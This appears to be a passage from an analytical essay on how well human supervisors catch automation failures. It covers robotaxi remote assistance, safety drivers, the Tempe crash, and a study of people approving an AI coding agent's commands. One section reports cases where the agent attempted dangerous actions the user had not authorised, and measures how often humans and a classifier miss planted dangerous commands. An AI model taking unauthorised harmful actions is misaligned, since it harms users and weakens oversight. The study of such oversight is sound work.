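The supervisor may also be busy with one car when another needs him. The following example is invented. It uses the same 50 cars and assumes that requests arrive at random and vary randomly in length, with an average of three minutes. The probability that a car waits longer than a time t is then

(Nλ/μ) × exp(−(μ − Nλ) × t),

where μ is the number of requests the supervisor could handle in an hour of non-stop work, here 20. With 50 cars, Nλ is 5, so he is busy a quarter of the time and about a fifth of requests wait more than a minute. Waits grow quickly if the company gives him more cars of the same quality.

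| Cars per supervisor | Time busy | Average wait | Requests that wait over a minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 25% | 1 minute | 19% |
| 100 | 50% | 3 minutes | 42% |
| 150 | 75% | 9 minutes | 69% |

Now suppose each car needs help a tenth as often, and the company gives him 500 cars instead of 50. He still gets five requests an hour, and the waits are the same as before. Each car is ten times safer because λ has fallen tenfold and m has not changed.

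This works only if the requests are unrelated. If ten cars need help at the same moment, the last one waits about 27 minutes while the other nine are helped. A problem that stops many cars at once also causes longer waits in a larger group. A power cut that stops one car in five stops 10 in a group of 50 and 100 in a group of 500, and the last of those 100 waits almost five hours. The better software doesn't help with this unless it also handles power cuts better.

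Companies can reduce ordinary waits by letting supervisors share a queue. If ten supervisors share 500 of the original cars, only about 3 requests in 10,000 have to wait, because somebody is nearly always free. But if a power cut stops one car in five, the last car still waits about 27 minutes, the same as if each supervisor handled 50 cars separately. A company that measured waits only on normal days would have no warning of this delay.

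### Supervising merges from a distance

Hickert, Yan and Wu (2024), in *A Data-Informed Analysis of Scalable Supervision for Safety in Autonomous Vehicle Fleets*, estimated how many remote supervisors a region would need if they watched cars only at dangerous moments. They used traffic counts from one Wednesday in August 2018 to simulate a day at 1,097 points where lanes merge on motorways in three Californian counties. A self-driving car got a supervisor if it and a vehicle already in the other lane could both reach the merge point within five seconds. The table shows the results when a quarter of vehicles drove themselves and did not communicate with each other.

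| County | Supervisors needed on average | Supervisors needed at the busiest moment | Needed at the busiest moment with one per car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orange | 7.2 | 24 | 3,406 |
| San Bernardino | 5.7 | 22 | 3,400 |
| Los Angeles | 8.1 | 32 | 5,067 |

Sharing supervisors among cars cut the number needed by more than 99%, and cooperation between cars reduced it further in most cases. With three-quarters of vehicles driving themselves, Los Angeles needed 67 supervisors at the busiest moment, or 38 if the cars broadcast their movements and made room for each other.

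A company has to choose its staffing before it knows the day's traffic. For this, Hickert and colleagues use a formula in which a car that finds nobody free merges unsupervised. If A is the average number of merges that need watching at once and k is the number of supervisors, the share of merges that go unsupervised is

(A^k/k!) / (1 + A + A²/2! + … + A^k/k!).

If A is 10, ten supervisors leave 21% of merges unsupervised, twenty leave 0.19%, and thirty leave about two in ten million. Three regions of this size would need 60 supervisors in total to reach 0.19% with separate teams, but 46 with one shared team. Hickert and colleagues also found that one team for the three counties needed fewer people than three teams, and that the saving was larger when they required higher reliability.

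These figures show how often a person would be available, not how many crashes they would prevent. The study leaves breaks, time between tasks and other human factors to later work. It justifies the five seconds partly by citing the review by Zhang and colleagues, in which most average takeover times were shorter. However, averages don't show the slowest responses. The formula also assumes that merges need attention independently of each other, which would not be true in a sudden storm.

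### Help that can wait and rescue that cannot

A bad merge can become a crash within seconds. In the queue example, the supervisor is busy a quarter of the time, so he would be unavailable in about a quarter of the cases where a car needed rescue within three seconds. Even if he were free, he would have to work out where the car was and what was going wrong. But a car that has stopped somewhere safe and needs a route around a closed road can wait for him.

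Companies therefore try to build vehicles that never need an urgent rescue. Aurora, which operates driverless trucks, requires its trucks to stay safe if nobody answers their request for help, for instance by pulling off the motorway. Correa-Jullian, McCullough and colleagues (2022), in *Safety Hazard Identification for Autonomous Driving Systems Fleet Operations*, likewise expect a driverless car to bring itself to a safe stop when it can't continue. In their analysis, a remote operator is a further safeguard who can send the car a path if it fails to stop safely on its own. A slow answer then causes a delay rather than a crash, as long as the car notices its own problem and has somewhere safe to stop.

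### What Waymo and Tesla disclosed

Early in 2026, US Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how people assist their vehicles remotely. Waymo replied that about 70 agents are on duty at any time for a fleet of over 3,000 cars, or roughly 43 cars per agent. The number of moving cars per agent is lower because some of the fleet is always parked. Half of the agents work in the United States and half in the Philippines.

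Waymo's agents answer questions sent by the cars rather than watching them. Each question goes to a free agent from a shared pool, who answers on average within seconds. The car keeps driving itself and can reject the advice. A specialist team in the United States deals with collisions and other complicated events. If a car has stopped in a lane of a fast road, this team can prompt it to move onto the shoulder at 2 mph, but Waymo had never used this tool outside training.

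The website Human Progress takes the ratio as evidence that the cars handle the vast majority of situations alone. Waymo's mileage supports this, since Waymo (2026) reports that the fleet drives over four million miles a week, which leaves less than 11 seconds of an agent's working time per mile. But if each request took half a minute, agents would still have time for one about every three miles. Cars run by Cruise, a former competitor, triggered a remote intervention every 2.5 to 5 miles, according to a report that Hickert and colleagues cite.

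Waymo treats the rate at which its cars ask remote agents for help as confidential, and *Remote Back Seat Operators*, the report by Markey's office, says that none of the seven companies disclosed theirs. Waymo says its cars resolve the vast majority of their questions before an agent answers, so most of the requests counted in such a rate would not be automation failures.

Tesla's remote operators also wait for requests, but they can do more. According to Tesla's reply, they can change a car's path and, as a last resort, drive it directly at up to 10 mph. That is enough to move a stranded car out of a junction, but not to prevent a crash at normal speed. Tangermann (2026), in *It Turns Out That When Waymos Are Stumped, They Get Intervention*, reports that about a month before the reply, a Tesla vice-president told senators that the driving controls "cannot be accessed from outside the vehicle".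 He was talking about security, so he may have meant only that hackers could not reach them. Tesla did not disclose how many operators it has.

Remote help can also cause harm. Markey's office cites a federal investigation that found a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out, after a remote agent gave the car incorrect information. If the car would otherwise have waited, this mistake adds to h, the harm that supervisors cause. All seven companies had given assurances that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice. But a car that requests help because its software is uncertain may not be able to detect a wrong answer.

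### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and disabled many traffic lights. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send a human agent a request to confirm that it is safe to proceed, and wait for the answer. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that a "concentrated spike" in requests created a backlog. Waymo had introduced these checks early in its service, and they had worked in smaller power cuts.

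In a filing with California's utilities regulator, Waymo (2026) says its cars had no notable trouble for the first few hours. At about 5 pm, requests rose far above their usual level and answers slowed. Waymo suspended its service at 5:55 pm. Between noon and 11 pm, 829 of its cars drove in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. The number of stops overstates the problem, because some were due to ordinary traffic and over 96% ended with the car driving on by itself. According to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026), Waymo knew of 62 cars that its own staff or tow trucks had to retrieve.

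A car that stops and waits may be safe for its passengers but dangerous for other people. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) describes an ambulance that arrived 40 minutes late after a stationary Waymo car blocked its way. The city identified 42 incidents involving driverless cars during the power cut that afternoon and evening, compared with six on the previous Saturday. It acknowledges that the effects of the cars are hard to separate from those of the power cut, but thinks its busy staff left many incidents unrecorded.

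The emergency services' own backup, a hotline to Waymo, failed at the same time. Dispatchers called it 31 times, and one spent 53 minutes on a single call, mostly on hold. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, says Waymo blamed the surge in requests for delays in both remote assistance and the hotline. The power cut therefore weakened two safeguards that might have seemed independent.

Stalled cars also blocked one another, according to Stanford's Center for Internet and Society. Agents may then have to free them in a particular order, and a car may be unable to move even after an agent answers its request. The 27-minute figure in the queue example assumes that the tenth request takes no longer than the first, so it would be too low for such a jam.

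Koopman told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" and not a fault in the cars' software. Hiring enough agents for such a surge would leave most of them idle on ordinary days, so it may be cheaper to reduce the number of requests. Waymo can now mark an area as having a blackout so that cars there send fewer requests. Its staff also get an alert when requests about dark traffic signals suddenly increase. Zoox, another robotaxi company, says it will take cars out of service when its remote staff are too busy.

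When cars send fewer confirmation requests, people also have fewer chances to stop one that has misread a dark junction. That may be acceptable if the cars rarely make this mistake, as the 7,000 crossings suggest. But Waymo's fix addresses a cause that the company has already seen. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), Koopman argues that regulators should demand proof that robotaxis can also handle an earthquake.

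### Rules for remote assistance

A 2024 California law gave autonomous vehicle companies until 1 July 2026 to staff a hotline that connects emergency workers to a person within 30 seconds. The law does not cover the cars' own requests for help. San Francisco has asked state regulators to also require emergency plans that match the size of each company's fleet. KQED reported that the mayor asked the state for tighter rules after a traffic breakdown on 4 July 2026. In March, Senator Markey's office had found no federal standards for remote assistance. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) covered his call for such standards.

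Regulators could also limit the number of cars per person. According to Human Progress, China long required about one remote operator for every three vehicles, but has since relaxed the rule. With three of the cars from the queue example, the last would wait only about six minutes even if all three needed help at once. But if those cars needed help a tenth as often, each operator would get a request about once every 33 hours of work, and would again have little practice and little reason to expect the next one.

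## Measuring the two factors in real operation

A regulator deciding how many cars one person may supervise would want to know how often the cars fail (λ) and what share of those failures the person misses (m). Crash counts under supervision give only the rate of missed failures, F = λm, so they can't be used to work out λ and m separately.

Suppose two companies each have one crash per 100,000 hours of supervised driving. At the first, the software fails once every 1,000 hours and the drivers miss 1% of failures. At the second, the software fails once every 50,000 hours and the drivers miss 50%. If both companies remove their drivers, crashes will become 100 times as frequent at the first and twice as frequent at the second. A good supervised record can come from good software or good supervisors, so a company that credits the software may remove drivers who were preventing most of its crashes.

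To separate the two factors, someone has to count rescues as well as crashes. Then λ is (crashes + rescues)/hours, and m is crashes/(crashes + rescues). Crashes are fairly easy to count, but rescues are harder to recognise because the driver just touches the brake and the trip continues.

### Counting interventions

Test cars log every *disengagement*, when the automated driving mode switches off, often because the driver has taken over. The number of disengagements alone hardly narrows m, because m depends on how many of them prevented a crash. Suppose a fleet logs 1,000 disengagements and 2 crashes. If every disengagement prevented a crash, m is 2/1,002, or 0.2%. If one in a hundred did, m is 2/12, or 17%. If only one did, m is 2/3, or 67%.

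Most disengagements are unnecessary. Careful drivers take over before they can be sure the car won't cope, which is what their employer wants. Schwall, Daniel and colleagues (2020), in *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data*, report that more than 99.9% of disengagements of Waymo's test cars would not have led to any contact if the driver had not intervened. Since 27 did prevent a contact, there must have been over 27,000 disengagements in 6.1 million miles, or at least one every 226 miles. Waymo's definition includes disengagements that had nothing to do with safety, but an engineer who counted every one as an automation failure would still overestimate λ about a thousandfold.

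Trends in disengagements can also mislead. Suppose a car fails 100 times in a year and its drivers correct 90 of the failures, but the next year they correct only 45. The car may have failed only 50 times while the drivers were as good as before, in which case missed failures fell from 10 to 5. But the log would look the same if the car still failed 100 times and the drivers paid less attention, and missed failures would then have risen to 55.

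The second possibility is realistic. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, think better software most likely makes drivers less able to disengage when they need to, because they trust the car more and pay less attention to traffic. They also warn that judging companies by disengagements per mile would encourage them to improve that number instead of safety. They use 51 months of Waymo's data to forecast future disengagements, but they recommend such forecasts for planning tests. In a longer version, *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) add that a major update also changes which failures a car's safety subsystem has to handle. This can also distort the trend.

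### Replaying interventions in simulation

A better method is to work out what would have happened if the driver had not intervened. Waymo gives the car's position, speed and sensor data from just before the disengagement to the same software version the car was running, then simulates the next few seconds. If the simulated car never touches the recorded path of another road user, the intervention did not prevent a contact.

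Even if the paths overlap, a collision might not have happened, because the other person would have reacted. Schwall and colleagues give the example of an automated car that slows for a pedestrian on the pavement. Its driver sees that the pedestrian isn't going to cross, so he takes over and speeds up again. In the replay, the automated car keeps slowing and the recorded car behind drives through it, but the person behind would have braked in reality. Waymo therefore replaces the recorded path with a model of how people brake and swerve, and checks again for contact.

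Waymo applied this method to all the driving its cars did with trained safety drivers around Phoenix, Arizona, in 2019. It counted 46 actual or simulated contacts. Of these, 27 occurred only in simulation, because the driver had prevented them. The other 19 really happened, though two would have been worse if the driver had not taken over. The table sorts all 46 by type.

| Type of contact | Happened as it would have without the driver | Prevented or made milder by the driver |
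|---|---|---|
| Another vehicle hit the car from behind | 13 | 1 |
| Another vehicle failed to give way | 1 | 10 |
| Another vehicle changed lanes into the car | 1 | 7 |
| The car changed lanes or turned across another vehicle's path | 0 | 6 |
| Other | 2 | 5 |

The cars had a contact about every 321,000 miles with their drivers and would have had one about every 133,000 miles without them. If every contact counts as an automation failure, m is 19/46, or 41%.

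That is a poor estimate of how well the drivers did their job, because it averages over different types of contact. Most of the contacts they failed to prevent were rear-end collisions, usually while the car was stopped or slowing normally. A person can do little about these, and the automation had rarely made a mistake. The six cases in which the car moved into another vehicle's path are closer to automation failures, although other drivers were partly to blame for several of them. The safety drivers prevented or softened all six.

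Replays can also help measure h, the harm that supervisors cause. If a driver takes over and crashes but the simulated car does not, the intervention probably caused the crash.

The replays depend on Waymo's own models of human behaviour. These gave one response to each situation, whereas real drivers vary, and Schwall and colleagues call such simulations "informative, but not definitive". Miles driven with nobody at the wheel provide one check. Waymo's cars drove 65,000 such miles between January 2019 and September 2020, and had one contact. The replays predict about half a contact over that distance. The result is consistent with that prediction, but also with predictions several times higher or lower.

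Replays of interventions also leave out failures that nobody noticed and that did no harm. If a car runs a red light at an empty junction while its driver looks at his phone, there is no disengagement or crash. Unless someone reviews the whole drive, the driver's miss goes uncounted and he seems more reliable than he is.

Waymo nevertheless uses replays to help decide when a car can operate without its driver. According to *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020), it compares the collision rates predicted by the replays with those of human drivers. It also runs tests on closed courses to check whether the simulated car performs like the real one, for instance in hard braking. Waymo considers neither simulation nor road driving enough on its own.

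### When nobody has seen a failure

The most serious failures are so rare that a company may never have seen one. If failures happen at random at a constant rate λ per mile, the probability of seeing none in n miles is exp(−λn). This drops to 5% when λn is about 3, so after n miles without a failure, one can say with 95% confidence that λ is below

3/n.

As Zhao and colleagues explain, this means that if the true rate were above 3/n, the chance of such a clean record would have been at most 5%. It doesn't mean that there is a 95% probability that the true rate is below 3/n.

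None of Waymo's actual or simulated contacts was in the two most severe of four injury classes. For 6.1 million miles, the formula gives an upper limit of one such contact every 2 million miles. American drivers have a fatal crash about once every 92 million miles, according to the 2013 figure that Zhao and colleagues use. To show with 95% confidence that a car is at least that safe, a company would need to drive 275 million miles without a fatality, 45 times the 6.1 million that Waymo's cars drove.

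Evidence from before the road tests can change this requirement. Zhao and colleagues developed a method that starts from engineers' confidence that a car meets its design goal, and makes the most pessimistic assumptions consistent with that confidence. The car needs 69 million miles without a fatality if engineers are 90% confident that it is a hundred times safer than human drivers, and 476 million if they are 10% confident. All these calculations assume that the car and its surroundings stay the same, so a major software update could restart the count.

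How precisely a company can estimate m depends on the number of failures rather than the number of miles. If supervisors catch all of N failures, m is probably below about 3/N, so a company needs 300 failures without a miss to show that m is probably under 1%. The table shows how much a company could learn about its drivers from 300,000 hours of driving without a missed failure.

| Hours between failures | Failures in 300,000 hours | Upper limit for m (95% confidence) |
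|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 300 | 1% |
| 10,000 | 30 | 10% |
| 100,000 | 3 | 63% |

The upper limit for F is one missed failure per 100,000 hours in every row because it depends only on the hours driven. As the automation improves, the same amount of driving is equally good evidence about the whole system but much weaker evidence about the supervisor. The evidence about Waymo's drivers is also weak. Even if they prevented all six contacts in which the car moved into another vehicle's path, their m for such cases could be as high as 39%.

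A company that wants to know whether its cars are in the valley, where better automation raises total risk, needs to measure m at several failure rates. It will have the least data for the lowest rates.

### The fatal crash in Tempe

Sometimes investigators can reconstruct a single miss in detail. On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car was driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, at about 45 mph with one safety driver aboard. It hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road outside a crosswalk. The timeline below comes from the official investigation report, the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

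| Seconds before impact | What the car did | What the driver did |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 | Drove normally | Looked down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Detected the woman by radar and classified her as a vehicle | Still looking down |
| 5.2 to 1.5 | Reclassified her several times as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object | Still looking down |
| 1.2 | Recognised that a collision was imminent, but held back from braking | Looked up about a second before impact |
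| 0.2 | Sounded an alert and began a plan to slow gradually | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Handed over control | Started to steer |

Whenever the software reclassified the woman, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not tell that she was crossing the road. It also did not account for pedestrians who cross away from a crosswalk. Uber had programmed the car to wait a second before any emergency braking, to avoid braking hard for false alarms. The company relied on the driver to respond during that second, but the car did not warn the driver, so the failure was effectively silent.

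The driver's phone was streaming a television show. She looked down for 34% of the time the car was moving, including 26.5 seconds without a break on an earlier pass along the same stretch of road. The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to see the woman and start to respond. The driver therefore failed at the first stage, noticing, so the crash is little evidence of whether she could have handled the emergency if she had been watching.

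Until the autumn of 2017, a second employee sat in the passenger seat and recorded unusual events on a laptop. Uber then installed a tablet that made this task simpler, assigned the task to the driver and removed the second employee, which let the company run more cars. The NTSB objected that the second employee could also have spotted hazards and reminded the driver of her duties. The driver also sometimes looked away from the road to use the tablet.

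The crash shows how a trained supervisor can miss a failure, but not how often this happens. Uber's cars had driven that 11.2-mile route about 50,000 times, and drivers told investigators they regularly encountered people crossing outside crosswalks. To calculate m, we would need to know how often the software misjudged such people and the driver braked in time.

Uber could have learned something about m without waiting for failures, because a camera in each car filmed the driver. On this trip, the driver was looking down about a third of the time. That would have been an obvious warning, although it isn't the same as a miss probability, since she might have looked up in time to respond to a hazard. But Uber's supervisors rarely checked the videos, and usually did so only after someone had reported a problem. They caught 18 drivers breaking the phone rules between April 2017 and February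 2018, but we can't infer how common phone use was from such selective checks.

The investigation also covers a different backup, the automatic emergency braking that Volvo had built into the car. This switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Volvo simulated the crash with the braking active and 20 variations in how the woman walked. The car avoided her in 17 of them and slowed to under 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, so the results may be too favourable, but they suggest that Uber had disabled a backup that might have worked when the driver failed.

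### What trained safety drivers have achieved

Waymo's safety drivers have prevented or softened serious crashes, so one driver watching television does not show that safety drivers are poor backups in general. By late 2020 Waymo's cars had driven over 20 million miles on public roads, most of them with a trained person at the wheel. In the 2019 data, seven incidents involving safety drivers were severe enough to set off an airbag in at least one vehicle, or would have been if the driver had not intervened. The drivers prevented or softened five of them. In one of the other two, a speeding car hit the Waymo from behind, and in the other, a car ran a red light.

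Uber's earlier record was not obviously bad either. Apart from the fatal crash in Tempe, its test cars had 37 crashes and incidents while driving themselves between September 2016 and March 2018. In 33 of these, another vehicle hit the test car. In one of the other four, the safety driver swerved away from an oncoming car and hit a parked one, which may have been the best option.

This is evidence that people who are trained and paid to supervise can catch many dangerous situations, at least while they still have something to do. Waymo's replays are much stronger evidence than Uber's crash count because they include the crashes that drivers prevented. But even in the replays, without a driver, no contact reached the two most severe classes. The absence of very severe crashes in Waymo's data must therefore be partly due to the software and partly to the roads, where the speed limit was 45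 mph at most.

### Tesla's robotaxis with and without safety monitors

Tesla's robotaxi service has run both with and without a human supervisor in the car, so it might offer a test of what supervisors contribute. Techdirt's *Trump NHTSA ‘Investigates’ Tesla Robotaxis* (2025) reports that the service started in Austin in June 2025 with about a dozen cars, each with a human observer in the front seat. Tesla began to remove these *safety monitors* in January 2026.

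The most complete count comes from a newsletter critical of Tesla. Motorhead (2026), in *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, counts 43 robotaxi crashes in NHTSA's data from July 2025 to September 2026, 19 with a monitor aboard and 24 without. The cars without monitors covered nearly 2 million miles in that time, or about 83,000 miles per crash. Osmonbekov's figure of one crash every 57,000 miles may come mostly from cars with monitors.

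The reported crash rate was lower without monitors, but the difference is small enough to be due to chance. The driverless cars also had newer software, and Tesla had good reason to remove the monitors first where the cars drove best. The comparison therefore doesn't show that the monitors were useless or harmful. To estimate m, we would need to know how many failures the monitors corrected, and crash reports don't contain that number.

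In July 2026 Tesla's head of AI said the fleet had driven over 380,000 miles unsupervised with "zero notable incidents" (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*). NHTSA's data contain three driverless crashes a month from May to July, which Tesla evidently did not consider notable. Even if we accept its judgement, a clean record over 380,000 miles shows only that notable incidents probably happen less than once every 127,000 miles.

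Motorhead points out that driverless crashes then rose to nine in August and six in September, and argues that the robotaxis became less safe. But if Tesla's and Motorhead's mileages count the same kind of driving, the fleet drove about 1.6 million of its nearly 2 million miles after Tesla gave the earlier figure. Crashes rose because the cars drove much more, and the crash rate per mile probably fell.

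People also disagree about how to compare these rates with those of ordinary drivers, partly because the counts don't include the same kinds of crashes. Waymo's 2019 count included pedestrians who walked into a stationary car, and 14 of its 18 contacts in the "actual" category were too mild for anyone to expect an injury. Ordinary drivers often don't report such contacts, so official crash statistics make them look safer than they are. The type of road also matters, because city streets are more complicated than highways. And if a monitor is aboard, a good result would not show that the car can drive alone.

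The crash narratives are more informative than the totals. Motorhead found five robotaxi crashes in which a remote operator was driving. In four of them, the car had already stopped or could not continue by itself. These crashes mostly belong in h, because the car would probably have stayed where it was without the operator. Yet Tesla reported the automated system as engaged in all five, so anyone using only the totals would count them against the software.

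The latest figures are for Tesla's newer robotaxi, the Cybercab, which had eight crashes in its first two months of driverless service, according to Loynds (2026), in *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports*. Without the miles driven, we cannot calculate a crash rate or estimate how many crashes a monitor would have prevented.

### People who approve an AI agent's actions

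Software makes some of these measurements much easier, because companies can log every decision and run experiments without putting anyone in danger. Claude Code, a programming agent made by the AI company Anthropic, writes code and runs commands on the user's computer, and it can ask the user to approve each command that might do damage.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests, up from 93% in its earlier article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Anthropic suspects that many people approve requests by reflex, and notes that users reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes. But careful users would also approve most requests from an agent that rarely proposes anything dangerous. The rise in the approval rate could mean that the agent improved, that people checked less, or both.

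To measure m directly, Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. In each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, which would not really run. Only 143 testers refused it, so m was 86%. Early in a session, people caught about 17% of the dangerous commands, but after 50 or more requests they caught about 5%. This fits earlier research, cited in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), which found that people pay less attention to warnings as they see more of them. But part of the decline could be because the testers who got through 50 requests were people who clicked quickly from the start.

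The experiment has other limits. The testers were not working on their own projects and had nothing to lose if a command deleted files. They knew that someone was evaluating them, but not that the test was about dangerous commands. Developers might be more careful with their own data, or less careful after months of harmless requests. Anthropic was also arguing for its own product, an automatic classifier that replaces the human approver and that, it reports, blocked 89% of the same commands. Still, with over a thousand planted failures, the experiment gives a far more precise estimate of m than any of the driving records can.

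Measuring m is harder for failures that the agent produces by itself. For an earlier test of the classifier, Anthropic could collect only 52 real cases in which the agent had tried something dangerous that the user hadn't authorised. The classifier missed 17% of them, but with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. These cases also can't be used to estimate how often people miss such actions. Anthropic found them because an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later, so the set leaves out every case that nobody noticed.

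Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions where people approved commands by hand and 2.4% of those that used the classifier. These figures come closer to measuring F than m. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

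Many developers no longer approve each command. About 20% of new users' sessions run with full automatic approval, rising to over 40% by the time people have used the agent 750 times, according to Blockchain News's report on another Anthropic study. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of turns instead of 5%. They may have moved from checking every step to watching and stepping in when something looks wrong. The Decoder, covering the same study, plays down the increase in interruptions. Like disengagement counts, interruption counts don't show how many interruptions were necessary or how many failures went by without one.

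The experiment with planted commands also shows how much a person could add as a backup to the classifier. The classifier let 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands through, and the testers had refused only 6 of those (5%), compared with 15% of the commands it blocked. The same commands therefore tended to be hard for both to catch. If a developer behaved like these testers and checked every command as well, the share of dangerous commands that got through would fall only from 11.0% to 10.4%.

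## Ways to keep human backup effective

If Anthropic's testers are typical, a developer who checks every command adds very little to the classifier. A company can try to make its supervisors better at noticing, judging or responding to failures, or it can design the system to work without a supervisor.

### Making the automation announce its failures

An alert mainly reduces the chance that the supervisor doesn't notice a failure. If the automation announces a share c of its failures, then

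F = λ × [c × m(announced) + (1 − c) × m(silent)].

In an invented example, a car fails once in 1,000 hours and warns its driver of 90% of its failures. The driver misses 2% of the failures that come with a warning and 60% of those that don't. With λ = 0.001, the rate of missed failures F is 0.001 × (0.018 + 0.060) = 0.000078 per hour, or 78 per million hours. Of those 78, 60 come from the 10% of failures that give no warning.

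If drivers responded perfectly to every alert, F would fall only to 60 per million hours. If the software instead alerted drivers to 99% of its failures, F would fall to 26. In this example, better self-diagnosis therefore lowers F more than a louder chime would, even if it makes drivers rely on the chime. If they stopped watching and missed every failure that triggered no alert, F would be 118 with alerts for 90% of failures, but only 30 with alerts for 99%.

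Even with an alert, a supervisor performs worse than someone already doing the task. *Buzz Buzz* (2026), a paper on vibrating alerts for drivers, cites an experiment in which people using automation responded to critical events much later than people driving by hand, even with an audible takeover request. It also suggests that a highly automated car could warn the driver well before it reaches its limits, so the driver can take over at their own pace. That works for a limit the car can predict, such as the end of a motorway, but not for a sudden failure.

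The main drawback of more alerts is more false alarms. If the same car also gives a false alarm once every 10 hours, only one alert in 112 is real. If drivers start to ignore alerts and miss 30% of announced failures instead of 2%, F rises from 78 to 330 per million hours. If the car then fails a tenth as often but gives as many false alarms as before, only one alert in about 1,100 is real. False alarms therefore have to become rarer as fast as failures do, or drivers will have less reason to believe alerts as the automation improves.

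*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that overseeing AI agents wears down the abilities that oversight requires. It proposes treating experts' attention as scarce and using it only where it matters. If an agent asks for permission less often, a larger share of its requests can contain a real problem, which should make people check more carefully. But nobody checks the actions the agent no longer asks about, so the agent has to be good at choosing which ones to raise.

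### Planting artificial failures

Supervisors who rarely see real failures can be shown artificial ones. Airports do this with *threat image projection*, in which software inserts a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb into the scans of 1% to 4% of bags. When the screener reports something suspicious, the system immediately shows whether the item was artificial.

Planting extra targets helps people find rare real ones in laboratory searches. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, students looked for a letter T among Ls. Only 10% of the real displays contained a T, but the researchers mixed in extra displays that always contained one and gave feedback after each extra display. With these added, the students found more of the real targets and raised hardly any more false alarms. In a version with an eye tracker and two possible targets, the share of real targets missed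 fell from 32% to 24%.

The eye tracker also showed that people improved by looking earlier at items resembling the target planted most often, not by inspecting more of each display. So when students had to look for either a T or an O and every planted target was the same letter, they got no better at finding the other one. Similarly, a company that plants missed stop signs may make drivers better at catching those but not other errors.

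Planting targets can also make people see problems that aren't there. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) compared two ways of spending the same working time. In one, two volunteers looked at each image. In the other, one volunteer looked at each image and spent the time saved on planted targets, which raised the share of images with a target from 4% to 44%. With simulated tumours, planting probably increased the share found, but false alarms almost tripled, to about 20%. People became more willing to report a tumour but no better at telling tumours from harmless spots. Chen and Howe could not recommend a clinical trial. However, they planted targets far more often than airports do, and more false alarms may be acceptable if a miss is much worse.

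The results are less encouraging when people watch a continuous scene, as drivers do. In *The effect of prevalence in a continuous monitoring task with dynamic scenes*, Paavola and Moore (2025) had people watch pulsing grey discs for one that stayed faint too long. Some also had to report red circles that flashed up occasionally. The red circles did not reduce misses of rare events, and they increased misses of common ones. In *CCTV*, a study of video surveillance, 73 people watched 90 minutes of footage from an industrial plant, some of it with planted graphics. The graphics produced no statistically significant improvement, even when they were related to the events people were looking for.

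Airports provide the best evidence on whether performance with planted failures carries over to real ones. *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, by Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, compared 1.2 million projected threats at a European airport with 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through security. Screeners who found more projected items also found more real ones. But they found 79% of the real items, a smaller share than of the projected ones, so estimating m from projection scores would underestimate it. The study had no comparison group working without projected threats, so it doesn't show how much the projections improve detection.

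One reason for the gap may be that many projected threats look artificial. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) found that 34% of the images had a visible flaw or showed an implausible situation, as did 65% of those with items projected onto loose objects in a tray. Screeners may also remember the images. The airport's systems each held about 1,000 of them and replaced at least a tenth every year. Scores rose over the four years of the study, but Buser and colleagues could not tell how much of the rise came from skill rather than familiarity with the images.

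They also warn that projection can mislead screeners. If the system reports that a suspicious bag contains no artificial item, a screener who has seen only artificial threats may conclude that the bag is safe. They therefore recommend that airports keep running covert tests, which also make screeners expect real threats.

Planted failures also make it possible to measure m when real failures are too rare. But Buser and colleagues found that it took about 100 projected images per screener to roughly distinguish good screeners from poor ones, and at least 350 to do so very reliably. A car company would struggle to plant that many failures for each driver, because a car that deliberately runs a red light on a public road is dangerous. It would have to use a simulator or a test track, where drivers expect trouble.

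### Monitoring the supervisor's attention

A car can check whether its driver is paying attention and give a warning if not. *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024), from IIHS, a US road safety institute funded by insurers, describes 14 people who drove a Tesla with Autopilot for a month and had never used such automation before. At the time, the car checked attention only by detecting slight turns of the steering wheel. It gave 3,858 warnings in about 12,000 miles, about half of them while the driver had at least one hand on the wheel.

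Between the first week and the fourth, initial reminders per mile rose by 26%, while escalated warnings fell by 64%. Drivers had learned how long they could ignore the road before they had to nudge the wheel. Around the warnings, they looked away, took both hands off the wheel and did other things more often than before. A company that looked only at escalated warnings would wrongly conclude that its drivers had become more attentive.

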